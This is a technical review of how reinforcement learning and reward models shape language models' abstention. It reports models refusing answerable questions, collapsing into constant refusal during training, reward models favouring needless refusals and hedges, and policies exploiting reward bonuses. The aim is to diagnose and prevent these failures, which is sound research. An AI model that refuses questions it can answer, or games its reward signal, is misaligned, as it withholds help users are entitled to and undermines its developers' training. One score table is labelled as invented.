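For a policy that can't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions in the training data. With $k = 1$ and no penalty, if 10% of the questions are unanswerable, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when $p$ is below 0.11. The threshold rises to 0.43 at 30% and to 1 at 50%. Adding unanswerable questions therefore has a similar effect to raising the reward for abstaining, except that a policy can avoid it by learning to recognise those questions.

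Song and colleagues used this reward, with $k=1$ and $c=0$, to train four small models with different shares of unanswerable problems from SUM. Models trained without these problems almost never abstained. For Qwen2.5-7B, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed below 20% with a 1% share, rose to about 80% with 10%, and was about 95% with both 30% and 50%. The effect of a given share can vary widely between models. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's abstention rate barely changed with a 10% share but reached about 90% with 30%.

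Larger shares of unanswerable problems usually also reduced accuracy on answerable ones. Raising the share from zero to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from about 55% to 45%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% throughout. At a 10% share, most losses on individual benchmarks were 5 points or less, though they reached 10 points on a set of only 40 competition problems.

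Song and colleagues recommend the 10% mix, but they don't report how often the models abstained on answerable questions. Accuracy only partly reflects this, because it doesn't fall when a model abstains on a problem it would have got wrong. The missing rate matters most for SelfAware, a set of general questions on which Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rose from 1% to 94%. Song and colleagues take this rise as evidence that the model had learned to recognise its limits, but they tested only the 1,032 unanswerable questions and left out the 2,337 answerable ones. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that isn't mathematics would have scored even higher.

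*Abstain-R1* does report abstention on answerable questions. Its model first learned to imitate example responses, about half of them to unanswerable questions. It then went through reinforcement learning on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable. The table shows how *Abstain-R1* varied the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question while keeping that mix.

| Training | Answerable: correct (%) | Answerable: abstained (%) | Unanswerable: abstained (%) |
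|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No unanswerable data | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Example responses only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 |
| Full training, no penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Full training, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Full training, penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 1 cut needless abstentions by almost half and raised accuracy by 11 points. The formula predicts the direction of this effect. At a 30% share, $u/(1-u)$ is 0.43, so without a penalty, a policy that can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions gains by abstaining on hard ones. With a penalty of 1, it never gains from blanket abstention. The remaining needless abstentions must have another cause, such as errors in judging which questions have an answer, or behavior learned in the first stage. Even with the strongest penalty, the model trained with unanswerable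 data scored 10 points lower on answerable questions than the model trained without it.

An even split of answerable and unanswerable questions can work reasonably well if the model is good enough at telling them apart. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took models already trained on mathematics and trained them further with reinforcement learning on 2,500 answerable and 2,500 unanswerable problems. They then tested the models on AbstentionBench with a prompt that allowed abstention. The figures below are abstentions per 100 test questions, calculated from the published abstention rates and precision.

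| Model | Justified, before and after | Needless, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 23.3 → 25.4 | 1.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 → 31.3 | 4.4 → 6.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6 → 33.6 | 5.3 → 9.5 |

About 80% of the 14-billion-parameter model's additional abstentions were justified, compared with half of the smallest model's. Accuracy on mathematics rose slightly at all three sizes. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, the training raised abstention rates by only 1 to 3 points. (The paper is unclear about a quarter of this dataset. It describes one group of rewritten problems as very hard but solvable, yet the corresponding group in training earns its reward for the reply "False premise". If these really are the same problems, they teach the model to reject valid questions.)

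Another of their datasets had a lower share of unanswerable problems and did more harm. It combined 23,056 unanswerable problems from SUM (29% of the total) with 56,780 answerable ones. The models learned from it by imitating worked responses, then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics. With the ordinary prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version abstained on 46.2% of AbstentionBench and got 76.7% of the answerable questions right. The version trained with their own method, which teaches the model to compare the quality of two lines of reasoning, abstained on 26.1% and got 85.2% right.

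So the share of unanswerable questions doesn't predict over-abstention by itself. The two datasets also differ in size and training method, which Li, Zhou and colleagues didn't vary separately. One plausible reason for the difference is that imitation only shows the model what to do. Franzone and colleagues found something similar with their scorer. On the general benchmark, imitating the chosen responses raised Ministral-8B's accuracy from 56.8% to 60.3%, while DPO, which also uses the rejected responses, raised it to 72.7%.

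Summary scores can also hide over-abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench mixes answerable and unanswerable questions so that a model can't score well by abstaining indiscriminately, but whether this works depends on the score used. Li, Zhou and colleagues mainly report F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. About 47% of their test questions are unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would get an F1 of roughly 64. Their 14-billion-parameter model trained on the even split got 62.5 with the ordinary prompt. Reporting abstention rates separately for answerable and unanswerable questions would show when a program abstains indiscriminately.

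*Abstain-R1* found that a single unanswerable example in the prompt was enough to trigger abstention, and that one alongside four answerable examples gave the best balance. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding one unanswerable example led to 272 new abstentions on answerable questions across 13 models. In about three quarters of these cases, the model's previous answer had been good, with a word-overlap score of at least 0.5. These are effects of prompting and may not carry over to training, but they suggest that models readily copy abstention without learning when it is appropriate.

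There is little direct evidence about the best mix. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) calls the effect of fine-tuning data on abstention underexplored, and the comparison by Song and colleagues covers only small models and one reward. A developer can reasonably start with 10% to 30% unanswerable questions, include an answerable counterpart for each, and set the penalty $c$ to at least $k\,u/(1-u)$, where $u$ is the share of unanswerable questions, so that abstaining on every question never earns a positive average reward. At a 30% share and $k = 1$, the penalty should be at least 0.43. If needless abstentions still rise, the *Abstain-R1* results suggest trying a larger penalty before removing the unanswerable questions.

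## Testing the reward model before training on it

Carefully matched pairs make a blanket bonus for caution less likely but don't rule it out, and a developer can't find such a bonus by inspecting the reward model's weights. Scoring a few thousand test responses costs far less than a training run, so it's worth checking for the bonus before training. The five tests here are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. If a reward model fails an early test, it needs repair before the later tests are worth running.

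### Accuracy with and without a need for caution

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how accurately it ranks pairs of responses. A single accuracy figure can hide a bias towards caution. If 80% of the test prompts are unanswerable, a reward model that always ranks abstention higher scores 80%. For each behaviour, developers should therefore report accuracy separately for prompts that call for caution and prompts that don't. On those that don't, the rejected response should be needlessly cautious, because a reward model can rank a right answer above a wrong one and still rank "I don't know" above both.

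RewardBench, the 2024 benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, made this split for refusals. It has 154 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The average in the last column also covers three other sets of prompts that a model should refuse.

| Reward model | Right when it should refuse (%) | Right when it should respond (%) | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
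| Starling-RM-34B | 97.4 | 93.6 | 88.2 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 85.7 | 90.4 | 83.9 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 91.6 | 56.8 | 82.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 80.5 | 41.6 | 76.3 |
| UltraRM-13B | 66.2 | 94.8 | 54.3 |

Tülu 2 and StableLM 2 have almost the same average safety score, but StableLM 2 wrongly preferred the refusal on 43% of the harmless prompts and Tülu 2 on 10%. Refusal is the right choice for 490 of the 740 safety prompts, so complying too readily lowers the average much more than refusing too readily.

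The successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), is less useful for this purpose. It gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers describe each safety item as one refusal and three responses that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusing would get all of these right. The top model in their overall ranking scored 96.7% on safety, but that score can't show whether it also prefers needless refusals. They also left out underspecified requests, which might need a clarifying question, because people disagree about how a model should handle them.

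Malik and colleagues report two other findings that matter to a developer building a private test. The leading models on the original benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the new one, which uses mostly unpublished prompts. This is partly because the new format is harder, but they also suspect that some models had been tuned to the old test. They also found that reward models had more trouble with language models' natural mistakes than with mistakes the models had been told to make. Needless abstentions collected from the policy itself should therefore make a better test than ones written for the test.

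The closest public test for abstention with retrieved text is ContextualJudgeBench, from *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal et al., 2025). Of its 2,000 response pairs, 250 come with text that answers the question and 250 with text that doesn't. Each of these 500 pairs has one response that answers and one that declines, and the two kinds of response are similar in average length. The judges, language models that compare two responses, saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

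| Judge | Right when the text has the answer (%) | Right when it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 43.2 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 12.4 | 44.0 |

Most of these judges, which date from 2024 and early 2025, leaned towards answering. Xu and colleagues think that training models to act as judges may have made this worse. Only a few of the weaker ones, such as Prometheus-2-7B, leaned towards declining. When Franzone and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, on about 50 held-out pairs of each kind, it was right on 70.0% of the answerable pairs and 2.0% of the unanswerable ones, where guessing scores 50%. A policy trained on that score would presumably learn to answer whatever the text contained. (With only 50 pairs, the 70.0%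 could be off by 13 points. A developer should collect several hundred of each kind.)

So off-the-shelf judges and reward models aren't usually over-cautious, at least when the evidence is missing. Over-caution becomes a risk when a developer sees the low figure in the second column, adds pairs that favour abstention, and stops checking the first column.

### Facts the reward model doesn't know

The answerable prompts need a further split, because a reward model can't properly judge answers on subjects it doesn't know. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B to predict whether an answer was correct. For "unfamiliar" questions, which the model couldn't answer before this training, one version was trained only on correct answers and the other only on wrong ones.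 For familiar questions, both were trained on half correct and half wrong answers.

On new, unfamiliar questions, the first version gave high scores to both right and wrong answers, and the second gave low scores to both. Neither model had learned the facts needed to judge the answers, so each gave scores close to the typical label of its unfamiliar training examples. "I don't know" makes no factual claim for the reward model to misjudge, so its score is low compared with answers the model overrates and high compared with answers it underrates.

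Kang and colleagues also trained policies, which makes their evidence stronger than most results on reward models. The tasks were writing biographies and summarising plots. They trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's responses, some of which contained true facts that Llama 2 hadn't learned. They trained a "conservative" one on Llama 2's own responses, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects and so had low rewards. The standard model greatly overestimated the reward on unfamiliar subjects, while the conservative one did not. Policies trained with the conservative model made far fewer false claims than those trained with the standard one, and about as many true ones.

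That worked because the policy and the reward model started from the same pretrained model and so had roughly the same knowledge. If a developer trains a newer policy against an older conservative reward model, the reward model may give low scores to facts it doesn't recognise, and the policy would learn to leave them out.

The developer can sample several answers to each question from the reward model's base model and count the wrong ones. Kang and colleagues used 12 samples per question on TriviaQA. If the reward model prefers abstention to correct answers mainly on questions that its base model gets wrong, training it on more preference pairs about tone or length won't help. The reward model needs a reference answer or retrieved text to judge against.

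### Stock responses on every prompt

In the second test, the reward model scores a good response to each prompt and three alternatives. The developer writes two of the alternatives once and reuses them on every prompt: a polished abstention ("I don't have enough reliable information to answer that with confidence") and a polished approval request ("I'm ready to do this. Would you like me to go ahead?"). The third is the good response with three irrelevant citations added. The developer then measures how often each alternative scores higher than the good response.

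The scores below are invented. The first three prompts don't call for caution and the last three do. "Good" and "rejected" are the two responses in the original test pair.

| Prompt | Good | Rejected | Stock abstention | Stock approval request | Good, plus citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many sides has a heptagon? | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Translate "good morning" into French | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
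| Rename this file | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Will my next coin flip be heads? | 2.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| What did my neighbour eat today? | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Delete our only payroll records | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

This reward model passes the first test with 100% accuracy on both kinds of prompt. But on the three prompts that don't call for caution, the stock abstention scores higher than the good response twice, and the approval request does so once. Adding irrelevant citations raises the score on all six prompts. A policy that gave the stock abstention on the first three prompts would average 2.07, compared with 1.93 for good responses.

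The first test missed this because the rejected responses to those prompts were curt, such as "Not sure." or "Rename it?", and the reward model gives curt replies lower scores. The very short abstentions in the raw pairs from Franzone and colleagues suggest that a real dataset could easily have this flaw. During training, a policy will sooner or later produce an abstention that is longer and more polite than those in the test set.

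Developers have no agreed limit on how often the stock abstention can win on answerable prompts. If it wins on 3% of them, the developer should first read the prompts where it won, since some may have bad reference answers. Wins clustered in one subject are more worrying than the same number scattered at random, because the reward model may have learned a shortcut, such as preferring abstention on anything medical.

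The test also needs more than one wording of each stock response. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had five reward models and GPT-4o score five styles of response to sensitive requests: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, "partial compliance" (general information without usable details), and a full answer. 480 people also rated such responses. Of the four styles that withheld something, people liked partial compliance best, and it caused less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. But the reward models often rated it lowest, and several ranked the flat refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive.

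These results are about refusal, and people's ratings aren't a good target here. Participants liked full answers best even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance also hides that the model is holding something back, which would be a serious fault in an abstention, since the user needs to know that the answer is missing. But the study shows that a reward model's score can depend heavily on the form a refusal takes. A developer should test the reward model on at least a bare abstention, one that gives a reason, and one that suggests where to look. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so that model should write one of the versions.

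Stating a motive changed the rankings greatly. For requests that looked harmless, most of the reward models preferred full or partial answers when the motive was benign and refusals when it was malicious. This shows that reward models can respond to a condition stated explicitly in the prompt. But for requests that looked harmful, two of the models ranked the full answer first regardless of the motive.

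### Editing one feature at a time

If a stock response wins too often, the third test helps to find out why. The developer takes a response, changes one feature and records the change in score,

$$\Delta = r(x, y_{\text{edited}}) - r(x, y)$$

Useful edits include adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer, adding "Shall I go ahead?" before a harmless action, and replacing a source that supports a claim with an irrelevant one in the same format. If replacing the source leaves the score unchanged, the reward model isn't checking whether the source supports the claim.

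$\Delta$ should again be averaged separately over prompts that call for caution ($\Delta_1$) and prompts that don't ($\Delta_0$). Half the sum, $(\Delta_1+\Delta_0)/2$, is the blanket bonus, and half the difference, $(\Delta_1-\Delta_0)/2$, is the part that depends on need. Suppose an uncertain phrase adds 1.2 where caution is right and 0.8 where it isn't. The blanket bonus is then 1.0 and the part that depends on need is 0.2, so the reward model mostly rewards the phrase itself.

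Scores have no natural unit, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts a gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Another way to judge the size of a change in score is to compare it with the gap between right and wrong answers to the same prompt. *RewardBench 2* makes a similar comparison on questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model's scores should differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right answers.

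Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran tests of this kind on five reward models, including the leader on *RewardBench 2*. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers to questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. They argue that a reward model with knowledge of the subject should rank right answers without the hedge highest, followed by right answers with the hedge, wrong answers with the hedge, and wrong answers without it.

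All five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the right answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, because the hedged answer often scored below a confident wrong one. A small penalty for hedging a right answer would be reasonable, but these penalties often outweighed correctness.

Their results on length suggest that correcting this bias too strongly could reverse it. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with two right ones, one of about 171 words and the other padded to about 477. An older reward model favoured the padded answer. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, scored it so low that they sometimes ranked the wrong answer above it. Adding many pairs that reward uncertainty could similarly make a reward model favour hedging, and measuring $\Delta$ before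 and after adding them would show whether this had happened.

Fein and colleagues also offer a repair that needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal activations $h$ over responses with the hedge and over the same responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

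$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This reduced the bias in all five models without a significant loss of accuracy on *RewardBench 2*. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers when they could tell right answers from wrong ones and hedged answers when they couldn't, which is close to what a developer wants. The method didn't work well on more complex biases, such as a preference for agreeing with the user. Anyone who tries it on abstention should then repeat the first test, since removing the direction might also remove the preference for justified abstentions.

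### A rival that sees only surface features

Testing edits one by one can miss features that matter in combination, and the developer has to think of each edit in advance. The fourth test fits a simple model to the reward model's rankings, using only surface features such as length, number of citations, and whether the response contains an abstention phrase or ends with a question. A logistic regression on the differences in these features between two responses is enough, much like the one Miroyan and colleagues fitted to human votes. The developer then measures how many of the reward model's rankings the simple model reproduces on new pairs of responses.

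A high figure isn't necessarily bad, because good responses may differ from worse ones in length or format. The informative pairs are the ones where the surface features favor the wrong response. Suppose the rival agrees with the correct label on 700 of 1,000 pairs, and the reward model's results are as follows.

| Pairs | Number | Reward model right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features favour the better response | 700 | 670 | 96% |
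| Surface features favour the worse response | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 760 | 76% |

The rival reproduces 880 of the 1,000 rankings (670 that both get right and 210 that both get wrong). The reward model is 76% accurate overall, but it does worse than guessing when surface features and quality conflict. If the second row has hardly any pairs, the shortcut also works on the test set, and the developer needs to write pairs where it fails. Naboulsi's citation scorer, described earlier, had a similar problem because few of its pairs with equal citation counts contained any citations.

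Real reward models fail on such conflicts. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes results from RM-Bench, in which even the best of nearly 40 reward models was right only 46.6% of the time when style favored the wrong response. In RewardBench, Starling-RM-34B was right on 91.0% of ordinary instruction-following pairs, but only 31.3% of pairs in which the rejected response was well written and answered a slightly different prompt. Neither test covers abstention phrases or approval requests, so a developer has to build test pairs for them.

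### Picking the best of n responses

The fifth test most closely resembles training. The developer samples many responses to each prompt from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one among the first $n$. The developer then plots the selected responses' rates of abstaining and asking, and their average number of citations, against $n$ to see which behaviours the score favours.

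If the policy abstains with probability $a$ and the reward model always scores an abstention above an answer, the selected response is an abstention with probability

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a = 5\%$, this abstention rate is 19% at $n=4$, 56% at $n=16$ and 96% at $n=64$. If the score is unrelated to abstaining, the rate stays at 5%. As $n$ grows, the rate should rise on unanswerable prompts and fall on answerable ones. A rise on both suggests that the reward model favors abstaining whether or not the prompt can be answered.

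The test only works if the behaviour appears in the samples. The untrained Granite model has an abstention rate of 0.03% on MATH, so even a reward model that always preferred abstention would raise the rate to just 2% at $n=64$. To get more abstentions in the samples, the developer can tell the policy in some of the prompts that it may abstain, then score all the responses under the original prompt.

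Counting abstentions by hand would take too long, and automatic counts contain errors. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three models as detectors. When GPT-4o flagged an abstention, it was right 96% of the time, but it found only 77% of all abstentions. The 8-billion-parameter model they chose found 83%, with more false alarms. With a detector that finds 77%, a true rate of 40% would appear as about 31%. The curve would keep its shape, provided the detector doesn't get worse on the kind of abstention that the reward model favours. Checking some selected responses by hand at the largest $n$ would show whether it does.

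### Problems that appear only in training

Passing the fifth test doesn't guarantee a good training run. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses. The models' scores on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with how well the selected responses did on seven other benchmarks. They also trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores predicted the worst policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Reward models built on a different starting model from the policy's did much worse in training than their scores suggested, although they were good at picking the best of 16. These experiments measured general ability, so they don't show whether caution is harder or easier to predict.

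Training can also move a policy further from its starting point than selection can. Picking the best of 64 responses produces a KL divergence from the original policy of at most $\log 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2, and it can only choose among responses the policy already gives. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty has no such limit. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with surface features, policies could take hundreds of steps to start exploiting a bonus, and by then a policy may be writing responses unlike any in the test set.

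Most of these tests also score a single reply. RewardBench's only multi-turn data came from one older preference set, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues list their study's single-turn design as a limitation. This gap is serious for approval requests because the fiftieth request of the day does more harm than the first. A developer can partly fill it by scoring the stock approval request after conversations where the user has already approved 0, 5 or 20 harmless actions. If the score doesn't fall as approvals increase, the reward model doesn't account for the user's limited attention, and a separate rule has to penalize each request.

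Some failures don't come from the reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training on problems with numerical answers, with the usual hand-written reward for abstention. That reward always ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, so it would pass all five tests. When the penalty for a wrong answer set the break-even probability at 0.75, the model's accuracy rose past that within 40 steps and it went on answering 94% of the problems. When the break-even was 0.90, its accuracy on the problems it answered reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in another. In both runs it stopped answering within 80 steps, abstaining even on problems it had always solved.

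## Why training can end in constant refusal even when the reward is right

In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed explanation of why models stop answering altogether in some training runs, like the two in *Honesty Is a Race*. They derive the effect mathematically, reproduce it in two language models and propose a way to avoid it.

### Two kinds of question and one tendency to answer

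Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so $\lambda = 4.5$ and the break-even probability is 0.82. Half the training questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones, which averages 0.225 per question.

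A policy may not be able to treat the two groups separately, though, because the same weights process every question. In the extreme case, a single number $v$ sets the chance of answering any question:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The average reward is then $-1.475\,p$, where −1.475 is the average of 0.45 and −3.4. This is highest at $p = 0$, so training keeps lowering $v$, and the model answers fewer questions, both easy and hard.

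A policy with a separate $v$ for every question wouldn't have this problem. Its $v$ would rise on easy questions and fall on hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that with a weak KL penalty it ends up close to the best policy. They also study an intermediate case, where $v$ is a shared constant plus a term that depends on an internal signal of how likely the answer is to be right. That term can eventually separate easy questions from hard ones, but in the meantime the hard questions pull the shared constant down for both.

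### Why the policy doesn't recover

A small change in $v$ changes $p$ by a factor of $p(1-p)$, so this factor appears in the gradient of the reward. Che and colleagues point out that it also appears in the gradient of the KL penalty, which is supposed to hold the policy near its starting point. If $v$ starts at $v_0$, the total push on it is

$$p(1-p)\left[-1.475 - \beta\,(v - v_0)\right]$$

The table applies this formula to a policy that initially answers 88% of questions, with $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the usual range.

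| Chance of answering | $p(1-p)$ | Average reward | Push from the reward | Pull back from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | −1.30 | −0.156 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.74 | −0.369 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.015 | −0.0146 | 0.0033 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | −0.0015 | −0.0015 | 0.0004 |

Both forces shrink together, and they would balance only when the model answered about one question in a trillion. If the model could later tell easy questions from hard ones, the push to answer the easy ones would be about a hundredth as strong at $p = 0.001$ as it was at the start, because a policy that almost never answers gets almost no evidence about the reward for answering.

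The KL penalty can't rule out total abstention either, because its size is limited. In this example it deducts only 0.11 from a policy that never answers, while abstaining avoids an average loss of 1.30. Reversing the two distributions in the divergence would make the penalty grow without limit as $p$ approached zero, but developers don't normally use that version.

The average reward rises throughout. When $p$ is small, one unit of training time lowers $v$ by about $1.475\,p$, which lowers $p$ by about $1.475\,p^2$. This gives $p \approx 1/(1.475\,t)$ after time $t$, so the average reward is about $-1/t$. The reward improves quickly and then gradually levels off, much as it would in a successful run. The main clue of failure is that it levels off at zero, the reward for constant abstention, rather than at 0.225. In the fuller version of the model, Che and colleagues prove that the reward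 follows the same curve, up to logarithmic factors, until the model starts to separate the groups.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

That calculation follows the plain gradient of the reward. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which creates a second problem once answers become rare.

Suppose a group has eight responses, and seven of them abstain. If the eighth is correct, the rewards are 1 and seven zeros, and the correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65. If the eighth is wrong, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros. The standard deviation is now 4.5 times as large, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A penalty of 1 or 100 would give the same result. In a group of $G$ responses with one answer that is correct with probability $q$, the average advantage of answering is

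$$(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above 0.5. GRPO in effect replaces the designed penalty of 4.5 with a penalty of 1, which lowers the break-even probability from 0.82 to 0.5. If the model gets a question right 70% of the time, answering it loses 0.65 points on average under the designed reward, but when answers are rare, GRPO trains the model to answer it more often.

When several responses in a group are answers, the designed penalty matters again. So a policy that could treat this question separately would answer it in roughly one response per group. Its abstention rate would then depend mainly on the group size, which the developer probably chose for other reasons.

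In the example with equal groups, this flaw happens to keep the policy from abstaining on every question. The average accuracy is 55%, so under a penalty of 1, answering everything yields a higher average reward than abstaining. With a single $v$ and groups of eight, the policy would settle at one or two answers per group, spread over easy and hard questions alike. If the average accuracy were below 50%, the answer rate would keep falling towards zero.

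Eventually nearly every group consists only of abstentions, and these groups have no effect on training because their rewards are all equal. When the model answers with probability $p = 0.001$, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Some training methods discard such groups and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that resampling doesn't change the average update from the reward per response generated, so it can't repair the collapse.

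The GRPO results were checked by exact calculation and by training a four-parameter gate on a signal from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. When groups averaged fewer than about one answer each, changing the penalty did not change the push, as predicted. The checks did not include training a full language model with GRPO to test the shift in the threshold.

### Models that stop answering questions they can answer

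For the full training runs, Che and colleagues used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that flaw could not cause a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on short factual questions. About 80% of the questions were hard (estimated accuracy of 15% to 35%) and 20% were easy (at least 90%). Their automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, especially on hard questions. After correcting for this, average accuracy was about 46%, so answering everything would still have lost about 2 points per question.

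The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the response. The researchers could therefore read the exact probability of answering instead of estimating it from samples. They measured it on 500 easy questions kept out of training.

The median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. To check whether it had lost the ability to answer, the model was forced to answer each question 256 times at several points in training. Between 94% and 97% of the forced answers were correct. In each run, a strict statistical test showed that accuracy on at least 432 of the 500 questions was above the break-even probability at every one of those points.

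As a control, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random choices and the same KL penalty, but removed the effect of the reward on hard questions. The median probability of answering easy questions then stayed at 1.000 at every measurement, so the reward on hard questions had caused the collapse on easy questions. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured zero, compared with 108 in the control, and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 0.000000001.

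The average reward also roughly matched the prediction. It rose over the first part of training in two of the three runs, and the third run collapsed before that part ended.

They also ran the experiment once on Qwen2.5-7B, which was more cautious to begin with and answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when the prompt allowed abstention. It too had nearly stopped answering by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the average was only 0.65, so the model probably still left roughly a third of the easy questions unanswered.

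A late recovery fits the theory, because the part of $v$ that depends on the model's own signal keeps growing slowly and can eventually separate easy questions from hard ones. But the theory doesn't help developers much in predicting when this will happen. In the simulations, one setting recovered after about 33,000 units of training time, while settings with a weaker or a stronger signal hadn't recovered after 10 million. A single run can't show how often a 7-billion-parameter model would recover.

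### When to expect a collapse

In the class of policies that Che and colleagues analyse, a collapse requires three conditions:

- answering every training question loses points on average;
- the questions share a signal of limited range, so that training on one changes the tendency to answer others;
- abstaining is an action the model can choose during training.

A developer can check the first condition in advance by comparing the model's average accuracy with the break-even probability. The condition isn't rare on difficult factual questions. Che and colleagues mention AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts one point for each error. When it launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero.

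The experiments are narrower than the theory. Both models come from the Qwen2.5 family, the questions are short, and Che and colleagues chose the mix to satisfy the first condition. It is also unusual for a model to have to choose between answering and refusing in its first token, since most models can reason about a question before declining it.

Other studies let models decline in their own words, and some of those runs collapsed too. *KARL* describes GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with a penalty of 1. With 64 questions per batch, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning. With larger batches, its accuracy fell early on, but it didn't abstain on every question. The paper attributes the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were common early in training, and abstentions in them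 always get a positive advantage.

The next table compares this run with several from earlier sections. CRAG is the benchmark used for TruthRL, and the last five rows are from Mohamadi and colleagues. The accuracy column covers the questions a model answered before or without training to abstain.

| Training questions | Break-even | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, with retrieved documents | 0.50 | 53% | Answered 76% |
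| Natural Questions, batches of 64 | 0.50 | 41% | Answered nothing |
| Logic puzzles, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.83 | 84% | Answered selectively |
| Logic puzzles, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.91 | 84% | Almost stopped, then recovered |
| Logic puzzles, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.95 | 84% | Answered nothing |
| MATH, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.91 | 89% | Answered 66% |
| MedMCQA, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.67 | 50% | Answered 21% |

All three runs that collapsed, even temporarily, had an accuracy below the break-even probability, as the theory requires. The fit is less clear for the puzzles, because 84% is the accuracy after training without a penalty, and the model was presumably worse at the start. The last two runs were also below break-even but kept answering, so low accuracy is a useful warning sign but doesn't mean that a run will collapse.

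The difference may arise because these models chose whether to abstain after working on the problem, when they had better information about whether they could solve it. Another possible reason is that Mohamadi and colleagues reported MATH results from the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, so a later collapse would not appear.

The CRAG row helps explain why the usual three-valued reward has worked for others. Che and colleagues discuss two successes with it, TruthRL and *TIAR*, which used the same training questions. Both set the penalty to 1, so GRPO's replacement of the penalty changes nothing. Che and colleagues also suggest that the training data may not meet their first condition, and the 53% narrowly supports this.

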